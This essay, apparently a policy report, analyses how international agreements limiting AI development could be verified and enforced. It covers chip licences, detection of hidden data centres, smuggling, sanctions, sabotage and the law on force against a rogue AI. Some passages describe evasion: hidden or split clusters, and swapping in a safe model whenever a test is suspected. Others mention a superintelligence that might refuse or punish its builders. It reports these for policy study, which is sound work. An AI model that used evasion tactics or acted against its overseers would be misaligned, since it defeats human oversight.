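An operating licence goes further by letting the chip work only for a fixed time or a fixed amount of computing, after which it slows down or stops unless it receives a new licence. If a rogue AI were running on such chips, officials could slow or stop it by letting the licences expire, even if they didn't know where the chips were. But whoever issues the licences, or a hacker who took over the system, could also shut down another country's AI industry. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. In another version, the host issues its own licences from a few known machines while inspectors watch. The inspectors would learn how many chips were running but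 could not turn them off.

The third feature is a secure record. The chip starts only with approved software, which writes a signed certificate for every job. To reveal whether the operator has deleted any certificates, the chip also keeps a count of them that can only go up. If the operator hands over 5,000 certificates and the count is 5,012, twelve are missing.

All three features depend on a chip that a government cannot secretly alter, even if it has the chip in its own laboratory and billions of dollars to spend. Existing chips probably fall short of that. Baker and colleagues report that individual researchers with small budgets have broken the security features of leading companies, and that people found 55 weaknesses in Intel's and AMD's relevant technologies in 2024. Some products, such as iPhones, have become more secure, but a manufacturer usually can't repair a hardware flaw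 after selling the chip.

In an agreement between the United States and China, one side would also have to trust chips that the other side's companies had designed. China might suspect that an American chip contained a hidden way to switch it off. To check, Chinese engineers could take apart a random sample of chips and photograph each layer with an electron microscope. Modern chips have up to 100 layers, so this would be slow and expensive.

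Millions of chips are already in use without secure versions of these features. Nvidia shipped nearly four million chips for data centres in 2023, according to an estimate that Baker and colleagues cite. At $30,000 each, replacing that many would cost about $120 billion. A cheaper option is to put each existing chip or server in a sealed box with a small second computer that does the checking. The box would destroy the chip if anyone opened it. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers would need one to two years to develop such a box and another year to make and install enough. Inspectors would first have to find the chips by ordinary means.

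Even if engineers had started at full speed in November 2024, secure location checks would, by the shortest estimates, only now be ready, at the end of 2026. Early funding was small. Funders granted $4.1 million in 2024 for research on one leading family of designs and expected to give another $2 million to $10 million in 2025 for hardware of this kind. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues still knew of no working prototype of a chip that could prove its location. An agreement signed soon would therefore have to begin with human inspectors, cameras and seals, and add the built-in checks later.

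### Why rules on using a model are harder to check

A cap on how many chips a country may own is the easiest rule to check, because inspectors don't need to know what the chips are doing. A limit on training is harder to check, but a large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months.

Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. The 1.05-trillion-parameter model in the earlier example fits on eight chips, or 0.08% of those in the 10,000-chip data centre. If the operator used eight chips to run a forbidden model all year and recorded false jobs for them, a sample of 300 segments would have about a 21% chance of including a false one. The power meters would probably not detect use of eight chips either. Baker and colleagues think that only features inside the chips and taps on the links between them might reveal use on such a small scale, and neither is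 ready.

Sensor readings are hard to use to distinguish training an AI model from running it, because both consist of the same basic arithmetic. The distinction is also becoming less clear, since developers increasingly use a model's own output as training data. A rule that restricts training but allows use, or the reverse, would need a way to classify the computing that produces this data.

Records of use also contain what customers typed, which may include medical details or government secrets. Storing the records would add only about 0.01% to the cost of running the model, but some developers promise certain customers not to keep their data at all. Baker and colleagues suggest deleting records after a few days or letting large customers keep their own.

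Inspectors can repeat the use of a model more exactly than they can repeat its training. If an operator claims that a certain model gave a certain answer, inspectors can give the model the same question under the same conditions and compare the answers. This can prove that the recorded use took place, but not that no other copy was running elsewhere.

Rules on how a model behaves are harder still to check. An operator could give inspectors a safe model to test while using a different one, or switch to the safe one whenever a question looked like a test. Inspectors could prevent this by checking that the tested weights and code were identical to those in daily use. They would still need to know which tests to run, and nobody has a measurement that shows whether a model will attack a power station. A limit of 10^24 operations is easier to check because anyone can compare it with a record.

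Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a dangerous model's weights inside one well-guarded data centre and watching that building closely. Inspectors would then have to monitor one place instead of every computer that could run a copy. This works only if the weights have never left the building.

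## Finding development that states hide

A government cheating on an agreement would probably use a data centre it had never declared to inspectors. Detecting it would mean finding the building, the chips or the people who work there. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten ways of detecting unauthorised training and data centres, partly by how much access they need from the suspected country. The methods that need little or no access matter most here, because a government with a secret data centre is unlikely to let inspectors in.

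### What a secret data centre gives away

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) works out how small a project can be before each method fails. It measures size in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. The chip sales figures below come from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of smuggling to China.

| Method | Size of project it can reveal | Estimated reliability | False alarms |
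|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | About 10,000 H100s or more | One test found every data centre above 10 megawatts and none below | Rate not given; other buildings with large cooling plants |
| Electricity records | About 10,000 H100s or more, less clearly below | No figure | Rate not given; cryptocurrency mines, factories that run all night |
| Chip sales records | Any size, but small purchases are easier to miss | About 25% of smuggling comes to light (an assumption; range 10% to 80%) | About 20% of the alleged volume is wrong (an assumption) |
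| Intercepted messages | Any size, if somebody writes about it | No figure | Rate unknown |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Depends on how many people know | Unclear | Rate unknown; mistaken or dishonest informants |

Satellite images can reveal large data centres because chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. With 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hotel or supermarket. With 100, the whole installation fits into a 12-metre container.

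The satellite test included only four data centres below 10 megawatts, and intelligence agencies may do better than one open study. But even a good method produces many false alarms when it searches for something rare. If software scanned 100,000 large buildings, one of which contained a hidden data centre, and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, analysts would have about 1,000 false leads and one real one.

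A data centre's electricity use hardly changes between day and night, unlike that of most businesses. But cryptocurrency mines have the same pattern, and the United States alone has at least 137. The suspected government would also have to allow access to utilities' records, which would not include a data centre that runs on its own generators.

A state could also hide the data center itself. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out a deliberately concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that 100,000 could run under the sea, though only in demanding conditions. The heat from the chips would be detectable only in very shallow or calm water. Underwater microphones might pick up the noise if the agreement allowed them, and maintenance visits might reveal the site. A data center in a disused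 mine would be much easier to maintain, and the builders could disguise the construction as ordinary mining.

Sales records can show who bought AI chips even if nobody knows where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but had located the buildings for only 15% of them, having looked only for large buildings. They expect investigators could trace much of the remainder, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. That number is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

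Messages between the people involved can fill gaps in the records. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes such evidence about shipments to China and Russia. Outsiders cannot easily judge how often intelligence agencies intercept the right message, since the agencies have good reason to keep that secret.

For a large project, the staff may be the best source. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows about it has a 0.5% chance of informing an inspector in any year, and that they decide independently. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 92% with 500 people and 22% with 50. A frightened workforce might be far less likely to talk. Informants can also be wrong. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American officials relied on a defector, code-named Curveball, who had made up his account of mobile biological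 weapons laboratories.

### How the same project shrinks

Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and a state wants to complete one secretly in 100 days. Each of its chips can perform 10^15 operations a second but achieves only 40% of that in practice. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one chip performs about 3.5 × 10^21 operations, so the state needs about 29,000 chips. They would draw roughly 29 megawatts, enough for satellite images to reveal them unless the state hid them well. If the state took a year instead, it would need about 7,900 chips, a cluster too small for satellites to detect reliably.

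Better algorithms reduce the number further. If developers need a third as many operations each year for the same result, they need a ninth as many after two years, or one thirty-sixth if the yearly figure is a sixth. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, proposed bans start anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, so the table covers that range.

| Operations needed now | Chips now | After two years, three times as efficient each year | After two years, six times as efficient each year |
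|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10^27 | 290,000 | 32,000 | 8,000 |
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 3,200 | 800 |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 320 | 80 |
| 10^24 | 290 | 32 | 8 |

If the threshold stayed at 10^26, then after two years at the slower rate a developer could get the same result with about 1.1 × 10^25 operations without breaking any rule. If governments lowered the threshold to match, a forbidden project would need only 3,200 chips, or 800 at the faster rate, and its cooling equipment would look like a hotel's. The MIRI draft treaty's limit of 10^24 is already too low for satellites to help enforce.

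The rate at which training becomes more efficient is poorly known. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given performance in language models had halved about every eight months, which makes training about 2.8 times as efficient each year. Their range of 5 to 14 months gives yearly factors of about 5.3 and 1.8. After two years, about 1,000 chips could do the work of the 29,000 at the fastest rate, or about 8,800 at the slowest. The estimate covers only the first stage of training, in models released up to 2023, so it misses much of what developers have since gained from reinforcement learning.

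The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, has the same difficulty in *Plan A*, its July 2026 proposal for an agreement between the United States and China. The group is unsure how much a limit on chips would slow AI down, mainly because of the current rate of software progress. *Plan A* also notes that some algorithms might work well only at large scale. A small secret project would benefit less from those algorithms, so the table would exaggerate how fast such a project could shrink.

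### Smuggled chips

If data centers become too small to find, governments have to track chips instead, and American export controls show how hard that can be. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At 660,000, smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's AI computing power and be enough for more than 20 of the 29,000-chip projects at once.

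Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. An estimate based on chips that left legitimate supply chains came to about 530,000, and one based on sellers and their trade inside China came to about 700,000. The alleged cases add up to nearly 300,000 chips, and two cases account for about nine-tenths of them. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Courts have not yet ruled on most of these allegations.

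The rest is a guess about how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI based it partly on tax evasion, where investigators catch about 25%, and corporate fraud, where they catch about 33%. Its plausible range is so wide that the same evidence could imply totals that differ eightfold. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* suggests comparing the number of chips China has obtained with the number its AI models seem to need, as a possible cross-check. A large difference could mean that somebody is using chips for something undeclared, or just that one of the estimates is wrong.

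C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, reported in September that restricted chips were still being smuggled into China through universities and Southeast Asian intermediaries. American officials have reportedly hidden trackers in some shipments (TechRepublic, *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips*), but each tracker reveals only the route of its own shipment.

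These chips are hidden from the US government, but not necessarily from the Chinese government. Selling them is legal in China, and journalists found dozens of sellers on online marketplaces. If China joined an agreement, it could declare them. But it might declare only some, and American sales records would not show that the rest were in China.

New chips would be easier to control. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, TSMC makes almost all the most advanced chips, and three companies make the special memory they need. Building a secret factory for such chips is not currently feasible. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, governments would need to search only for chips that already existed when the agreement began.

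### Other ways to manage with fewer chips

A state could divide its 29,000 chips among 29 buildings, none of which would stand out in a satellite image. Until recently, slow connections between sites made this impractical. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 398*, describes work at Google DeepMind that cut the bandwidth needed to train across separate sites by a factor of 100. For the 1,050-gigabyte model in the earlier example, that would reduce one exchange over a 10-megabit link from 9.7 days to 2 hours 20 minutes. Scher and Thiergart had already warned that sites with about 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large training run, so they think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. However, using many sites requires more deliveries, guards and staff, any of which might expose the project.

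Reinforcement learning lets a developer split the work in another way. Most of the work is letting a model attempt tasks, which looks much like ordinary use. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests that a developer could run these attempts on the 95% of its computing power that inspectors monitor, and calculate the corrections to the model's weights on a hidden 5%. In a project with 29,000 chips, only about 1,450 would have to be secret. Inspectors might still notice the attempts in the declared sites' records, so this method seems easier to catch than an entirely hidden project.

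Improving an existing model can take little money and few chips. DeepSeek reported in *Nature* in 2025 that turning its base model into the reasoning model R1 cost about $294,000, excluding the cost of the base model, and used 512 chips. The MIRI draft would ban further training above 10^23 FLOP, which 29 chips would reach in 100 days in the example above. None of the physical methods could find so few chips. The main protection is to stop dangerous models from becoming available as a starting point, but developers have already published the weights of many capable models.

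A secret project could get a much better starting point by stealing a model. In testimony to a US congressional commission, Georgetown University researcher Lohn (2026) discussed China's efforts to acquire AI technology in the context of its past acquisition of foreign technology and sensitive data. A government that stole the weights of the 1.05-trillion-parameter model could run it on eight chips without training anything. *Plan A* depends on governments agreeing on whether they can prevent such theft, but the AI Futures Project does not know whether governments could judge this early on. A secret project might also train its own model on a better model's answers, without access to that model's weights.

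AI that does research could also help a secret project invent better algorithms. IFP, an American think tank, finds evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but says researchers understand much less about how much this would speed up AI development. That speed-up is probably the largest unknown, because it affects both the size of a hidden project and how long it would take to become dangerous.

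### Whether verification can keep ahead

The optimists emphasise the size of the leading projects. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, mostly because they are in enormous data centres or appear in manufacturers' customer records. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that about 99% of chips are in large data centres that governments could declare. In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, CSIS, a Washington think tank, expects that training one leading model will take millions of chips by 2030 if current trends continue. A project using smuggled chips would therefore fall far behind.

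The AI Futures Project estimates that a tenfold cut in computing power would make AI's rapid self-improvement about six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. A secret project with the missing 1.5% of the world's chips would have about 1/67 as much computing power as everyone else combined. If each further tenfold cut had the same effect, the secret project would need about 26 years (10 to 44 across the range) to make the progress the others could make together in one year. That fits Astral Codex Ten's figure of more than a decade before such a project could give a country a decisive advantage. But no single lawful company would have all the other chips, so the gap between real projects would be smaller.

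These estimates assume that governments with full access to sales records carry out a search that nobody has yet attempted. The AI Futures Project says its team had differing intuitions about secret projects. Its middle estimate is that a secret project would have 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of detection. That is a small share of the chips it expects to exist by then, but in 100 days they could perform about 5 × 10^27 operations, fifty times the threshold in the example.

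Whether this is reassuring depends on why a secret project would be dangerous. If the danger is that one country gets far ahead of the others, 1.5% of the chips is probably too little to do that. If the danger is that people lose control of any AI above a certain capability level, the project only has to reach that level, however far ahead the lawful projects are. That gets easier each year as training gets cheaper.

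Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of verification to fail as dangerous AI takes less computing power to train. Astral Codex Ten largely agrees about the long run. Once a university's computers are enough to train a dangerous AI, anyone could hide a few, and an agreement between governments that don't trust each other would no longer work. In the example, the number of chips needed would fall from 29,000 to 16, the number the MIRI draft lets anyone own, in about seven years if efficiency tripled annually and about four if it grew sixfold each year. Progress might slow before then, but verification still seems likely to work for only a limited number of years, and the disagreement is mostly about how many.

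States would also have to decide how much uncertainty about compliance to accept. An article in War on the Rocks describes the 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban, when Washington and Moscow could not agree on how many on-site inspections to allow each year. They based their proposed numbers on political judgment rather than seismology. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to check. An AI agreement could similarly cover only training runs large enough to find, but it would then permit the small ones that better algorithms are making more dangerous.

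### Restricting what researchers publish

Governments could try to slow the fall in requirements by restricting the publication of new training methods. If this reduced the yearly gain in efficiency from a factor of three to 1.5, the project in the example would still need about 12,900 chips after two years instead of 3,200, and satellites would have a reasonable chance of finding it. The 1.5 is hypothetical, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave the real effect of restrictions on research to future work. A secret project could also keep making its own discoveries or steal other people's.

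The restriction would mostly affect people who are not cheating. University researchers would lose access to methods they need, and safety researchers would find it harder to check one another's results. Officials would have to decide which papers to restrict, even though the same technique may make a medical model cheaper and a dangerous one easier to train.

Requiring every AI laboratory to keep its research secret would also make cheating harder to recognise, because a lack of publications would no longer be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb.

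Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* supports the opposite policy because "we could learn what's scary and stop doing that". Openness would let each country see what the other's declared laboratories were working on. But it would also give secret projects every new algorithm, and the AI Futures Project accepts that such projects can copy algorithms much more easily than they can obtain chips. *Plan A* therefore combines openness with strict limits on research into better algorithms. The AI Futures Project also mentions "filtered transparency", which governments might find easier to accept. For instance, inspectors might read the research and publish only part of it, though this would make them an obvious target for spies.

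## Making states comply

A government that signs an agreement on AI may later find that it would gain by cheating. Suppose it gains G if it cheats undetected and loses S if it is caught. If the chance of detection is p, its average gain from cheating is (1 − p) × G − p × S, which is negative only when p is greater than G/(G + S). With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 5, the chance of detection has to exceed about 67% to deter the government. Raising the penalty to 40 lowers that threshold to 20%.

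A severe penalty can therefore make up for patchy inspections, but only if the other states impose it. If they punish only half of the violations they detect, and the cheat keeps its gain in the other half, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 20% to 40%.

### When the prize seems unlimited

Some leaders believe that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate all the others. If the gain from breaking the rules is 1,000 instead of 10, a penalty of 40 deters only when the chance of detection is above 96%. No method of finding hidden data centres can ensure that high a chance of detecting a small, well-concealed project.

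The political scientist James Fearon thinks people exaggerate what a country would gain from a lead in AI. In an essay for Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND collection, he argues that even a country with a far better AI could not safely invade a nuclear power, because it could never test a disarming first strike in advance, and the defender could move its launchers at random or smuggle a bomb into a port. The lead might bring wealth and better conventional weapons, but not control over China or the United States. Fearon concedes that an AI able to persuade almost everyone of anything would be an exception, though he finds the idea fanciful. If he is right, the gain is much closer to 10 than to 1,000. But Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that leaders will act on what they believe about AI, whether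 or not it is true.

Leaders who fear losing control of the AI have less to gain from cheating, because they would be among the victims if that happened. The table uses an assumed loss of 5,000 for the cheating state if control is lost.

| Gain if the AI stays under control | Chance of losing control | Penalty if detected | Chance of detection needed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0% | 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 0% | 40 | 20% |
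| 1,000 | 0% | 40 | 96% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 40 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 15% | 40 | 71% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 40 | None |

In the last row, the government would not cheat even if nobody were watching. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, relies on this effect. It argues that stopping the race is realistic if world leaders come to believe the danger is real, but that monitoring and enforcement are still necessary because some leaders may not. The table supports both claims. A government that puts the risk at 5% is almost as hard to deter as one that sees no risk.

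Investigators also have to detect a violation before the violator succeeds. A state whose AI already dominates the others doesn't need to fear their sanctions, and if it has lost control of the AI, punishing the state helps nobody. Suppose a secret project takes 12 months and investigators have a 10% chance of finding it in any month. They have a 72% chance of finding it before it finishes, which is enough to deter the state in the first row. If governments then need three months to agree on a response and carry it out, only discoveries in the first nine months count, and the chance falls to 61%, which is too low to deter that state.

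### Withholding chips and money

The mildest penalty is to stop selling AI chips to the violator and close its accounts with foreign cloud companies. A cloud company can end access within minutes, but chips that the state already owns keep working unless they need an operating licence. Some chips also get past export controls, as smuggling into China has shown.

The penalty would hurt some countries much more than others. A country that imports all its chips could lose most of its AI industry. If the United States were the violator, the threat would have to come from places like Taiwan (home of TSMC) or the Netherlands (home of ASML), which both depend on American protection. China could hold back rare earth minerals, as it did in 2025, but that might hurt the American economy without stopping a project whose chips were already running.

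Sanctions on trade and finance are the next step. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft treaty, Article XII covers sanctions and restrictions on assets. Members would have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to enforce the ban on countries outside the treaty, but would not have to enforce it on those countries themselves. Sanctions can badly damage an economy, but this usually takes years, so they would rarely stop a 12-month project. They are more useful as a threat that leaders consider before starting one.

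Rewards can work the same way. Mueller suggests offering technology exchanges or other benefits that last only as long as the recipient behaves well. A state that cheated would lose them, which adds to S in the formula. The threat to end them is fairly believable, since withdrawing benefits harms the provider much less than fighting a war would.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of enforcement that needs no treaty. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call this enforcement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which no nuclear power attacks first for fear of retaliation.

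The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* argues that if a state tries to build superintelligence, its rivals have a strong reason to wreck the project before it succeeds. If the state keeps control of the superintelligence, it can threaten them, and if it loses control, every country is in danger. A state that expects its rivals to respond this way may decide not to begin.

The rivals could start with secret sabotage, then launch open cyberattacks, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answers critics of the plan by arguing that no superpower would stay passive while another turned a lead in AI into a permanent advantage. On this view, governments will threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, so the useful task is to make those threats less likely to end in war. That seems the best argument for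 taking the proposal seriously, even for people who dislike it.

But the comparison with nuclear weapons fails on timing. A country knows when it has suffered a nuclear attack and can retaliate afterwards, whereas sabotage has to happen before superintelligence exists, based on a guess about a rival's progress. Mueller expects outsiders to find that progress hard to track precisely, and much of it may consist of better algorithms, which satellite images don't show. A country that guesses wrong either acts too late or, if it overestimates its rival, attacks another nuclear power over an ordinary product.

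*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if the leading projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which it calls "a dangerously unstable situation". Mueller's essay gives some reason to doubt that they could become so resistant, because an attacker can choose among data centres, chip factories, power lines, software and staff, and needs only one weak point. Still, damaging a project is easier than delaying it for long, and a government that can replace its losses in a few months may not be deterred.

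Hardening data centres also guards against other risks. If foreign saboteurs can enter a data centre, thieves can steal the model weights from it, and an AI may find it easier to escape. Hendrycks and colleagues' proposal would give each government a reason to keep its rival's laboratories vulnerable. Citing their paper, Mueller mentions that the United States might even leave its own AI infrastructure open to attack to reassure others.

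The critics worry most about escalation. Threatening to retaliate in kind may not stop a saboteur, because a country that is losing the race might gladly lose its own AI projects if the leader lost its projects too. Mueller compares this to trading a rook for a queen. The victim would therefore have to threaten something worse than the loss of AI projects, and a small attack could grow into a large war. If secret sabotage became routine, staff who found an intruder in their network would also have to work out whether it was a foreign agency or their own AI. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wanted almost opposite responses to those two cases.

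### Armed force

If other methods fail, MIRI's draft treaty would recognise states' right to carry out narrow, targeted cyber and military operations against facilities that are developing superintelligence. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), Aaron Scher's presentation of the proposal, likewise includes destroying infrastructure among the possible responses to a violation.

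Data centres are already military targets. Defense.info reports what it calls the first deliberate physical attack on privately owned data centres. Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps then named dozens of facilities run by Microsoft, Google and other American companies as targets.

A major air force can easily bomb a known building, but keeping a government from starting again somewhere else is much harder. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded by expanding a secret nuclear programme that inspectors uncovered only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. After the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended its cooperation with international inspectors. An attack on a declared data centre could similarly end the inspections that showed what was inside it.

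Threats of force are also least credible against the countries that matter most, the United States and China, because large attacks on their data centres would risk nuclear war. A clause like MIRI's could deter a small country from hosting a forbidden project, but a US-China agreement would have to rest mainly on what each country gains from the other's restraint.

### Punishment larger than the gain

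If the penalty grows in proportion to the gain, the threshold stays the same however large the gain is. When S is four times G, the threshold is G/(G + 4G), or 20%. When S is twice G, it is 33%. Punishing cheats in proportion to what they won would therefore solve the problem of the unlimited prize, if anybody could enforce it. States could not, because they would be unable to punish a country with a decisive lead.

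Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes a different enforcer, the superintelligence itself. He wants governments and companies to declare publicly, in advance, that anyone who gains by breaking an agreement on AI should lose more than they gained. A later superintelligence would probably learn of this declaration from its training data. If it shared ordinary human ideas about treachery, it might refuse to serve the people who had cheated to build it, or punish them, and anyone tempted to cheat would have to consider that risk.

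An AI might not care about broken promises. Manheim replies that such an AI would be untrustworthy, so its makers would be foolish to build it. That doesn't follow for a government confident that it can train an AI to obey only its orders, as a government planning to cheat probably would be. Manheim claims only that the declaration would shift incentives "at least marginally", and since it requires almost nothing of states, that may be enough to justify it. The declaration could not replace penalties that people impose.

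*Treaty-Following AI* also proposes that AI agents help enforce treaties by refusing instructions that would break them. A government could use such agents to show that it intends to comply. But other countries would have to check that it was not secretly running agents without this restriction, so the problem of verification would remain.

### What the law allows against a rogue AI abroad

A rogue AI may be running on servers in a country that has broken no agreement. *Pacta sunt servanda...ab AI?*, a post on the Future of Citizenship blog, discusses the international law on using force to stop it. Little law has been written for this case, so lawyers have to reason from rules about states and armed groups.

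The United Nations Charter forbids states from using force against one another. *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies* (Terranova, 2023) lists three exceptions: the consent of the state concerned, authorisation by the Security Council, and self-defence.

Consent is the simplest legal basis for acting in another country. A government that cannot stop the AI can invite foreign engineers, or even foreign aircraft, to do so. Countries could also consent in advance, in a treaty that specifies who may act, against what, and after how much warning. MIRI's Article XII would do something like this for treaty members, but a treaty cannot remove the rights of a country that has not joined it.

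The Security Council can authorise force against a threat to peace before any attack, but each of its five permanent members has a veto. Two of them, the United States and China, have most of the world's AI computing power, and either could block action on its own territory. The Council is therefore most likely to be useful against copies of the AI in smaller countries that no permanent member wants to protect.

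Self-defence requires an armed attack, or at least an imminent one, and building an AI is not an attack. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen conclude that China's development of AI is extremely unlikely to justify American self-defence. The same reasoning would apply to a Chinese attack on an American laboratory. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor to prevent a future threat, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

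A rogue AI that had already crashed aircraft would make a stronger case for self-defence. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, explains that a state's cyber operation can count as force if it does physical harm, and that a growing number of states would also count serious damage to computer systems alone. But nobody may have intended the attack, and Buchan notes that lawyers have paid little attention to whether force has to be intentional, because with ordinary weapons it nearly always is. If the AI belonged to no government, the victim would also have to show that the right of self-defence covers an attacker that is neither a state nor a group of people.

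The closest existing argument is the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, under which a victim state may use force against an armed group in another country if that country's government will not or cannot stop the group. The doctrine's legal status is disputed even when it is applied to terrorists. The United States and several allies relied on it to bomb Islamic State in Syria, but Syria, Cuba, Venezuela and Ecuador rejected it. Russia condemned it in 2014, although it had used similar language about Chechen fighters in Georgia in 2002.

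Terranova writes about people who use AI as a weapon, but her main worry also applies to a rogue AI. Poor countries would most often be unable to stop an AI, so stronger states could claim a right to attack them even though they had done nothing wrong. She would drop the word "unable" and allow force only when the government is unwilling. A government that wants to help but cannot stop the AI could still consent to another state acting, which closes most of the gap left by her change, provided that somebody can reach that government in time.

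Even a state with a valid claim of self-defence may use force only when it is necessary. *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality* (Roscini, 2026) treats force as necessary only if the victim state has no reasonable alternative. If the host country could switch off the data centre, the victim would have to ask it to do so before launching missiles. A contact in each country who can answer at any hour is therefore useful legally as well as practically.

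Deleting the AI's copies over the internet might not count as force. Corn and Jensen find no rule that makes cyber sabotage unlawful in itself, although it becomes an illegal intervention if it coerces another state in matters that state has the right to decide. By that standard, removing a rogue AI from a foreign server looks easier to defend than the sabotage Hendrycks and colleagues propose, which aims to control what a rival builds. States also disagree about whether entering a foreign computer without permission is illegal in itself. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) explains that they disagree because a strict rule would protect a state from foreign intrusions but also restrict its own operations abroad.

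It is uncertain how much any of this would restrain a government. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint*, an opinion article, cites the American strikes on Iran in June 2025 and February 2026 as evidence that Washington treats the ban on force as optional. Lawyers at a London conference in October debated the danger of stretching self-defence to cover threats that a state merely expects, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *London Conference On International Law 2026* (2026). A looser rule would make it easier both to act against a rogue AI and to excuse an attack on a competitor's laboratory.

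### What happened under earlier treaties

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, also from the companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says its methods have historical precedents. Those precedents are mixed, and the draft's authors admit they are not experts in international law.

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and admitted inspectors in 1992. Their samples soon showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. When the inspectors asked to see two undeclared sites, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, then suspended the decision. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production in 1994 but collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, withdrew from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. It now has dozens of warheads.

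Detection worked in this case, more than a decade before the first nuclear test, but the response failed. The United States considered bombing the reactor in 1994, but North Korea had artillery within range of Seoul. The Security Council imposed broad sanctions only after the test. In the formula, p was high, but the expected penalty was still too low.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has stronger inspection rules. Members declare their stocks and factories, inspectors visit them, and any member can demand an inspection at short notice anywhere in another member's territory. By 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes in all. But no member demanded a short-notice inspection in the convention's first 25 years, partly because doing so amounts to a public accusation.

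Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The treaty's inspectors later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin again in 2017. In 2021 the other members suspended Syria's voting rights, a weak penalty. This suggests that inspections of declared data centres could work well even while undeclared ones stay hidden, and that members of an AI treaty should agree on penalties before anyone breaks it.

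The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed bad meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, and the Soviet Union could veto any investigation by the Security Council. No senior scientist defected until 1989, about 15 years after the expansion began.

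That is discouraging for anyone who hopes whistleblowers will reveal a secret AI project. At the 0.5% yearly chance of informing used in the earlier example, 10,000 people who understood the programme's purpose would have given the West about 50 informants a year. Frightened and closely watched workers evidently inform far less often.

Some Soviet officials also assumed that the United States was cheating, although it had ended its offensive programme in 1969. Inspections might have corrected that belief. Bessent makes the same kind of assumption when he claims that China won't pause. An agreement that let each side see the other's data centres could expose cheating and also weaken the motive for it.

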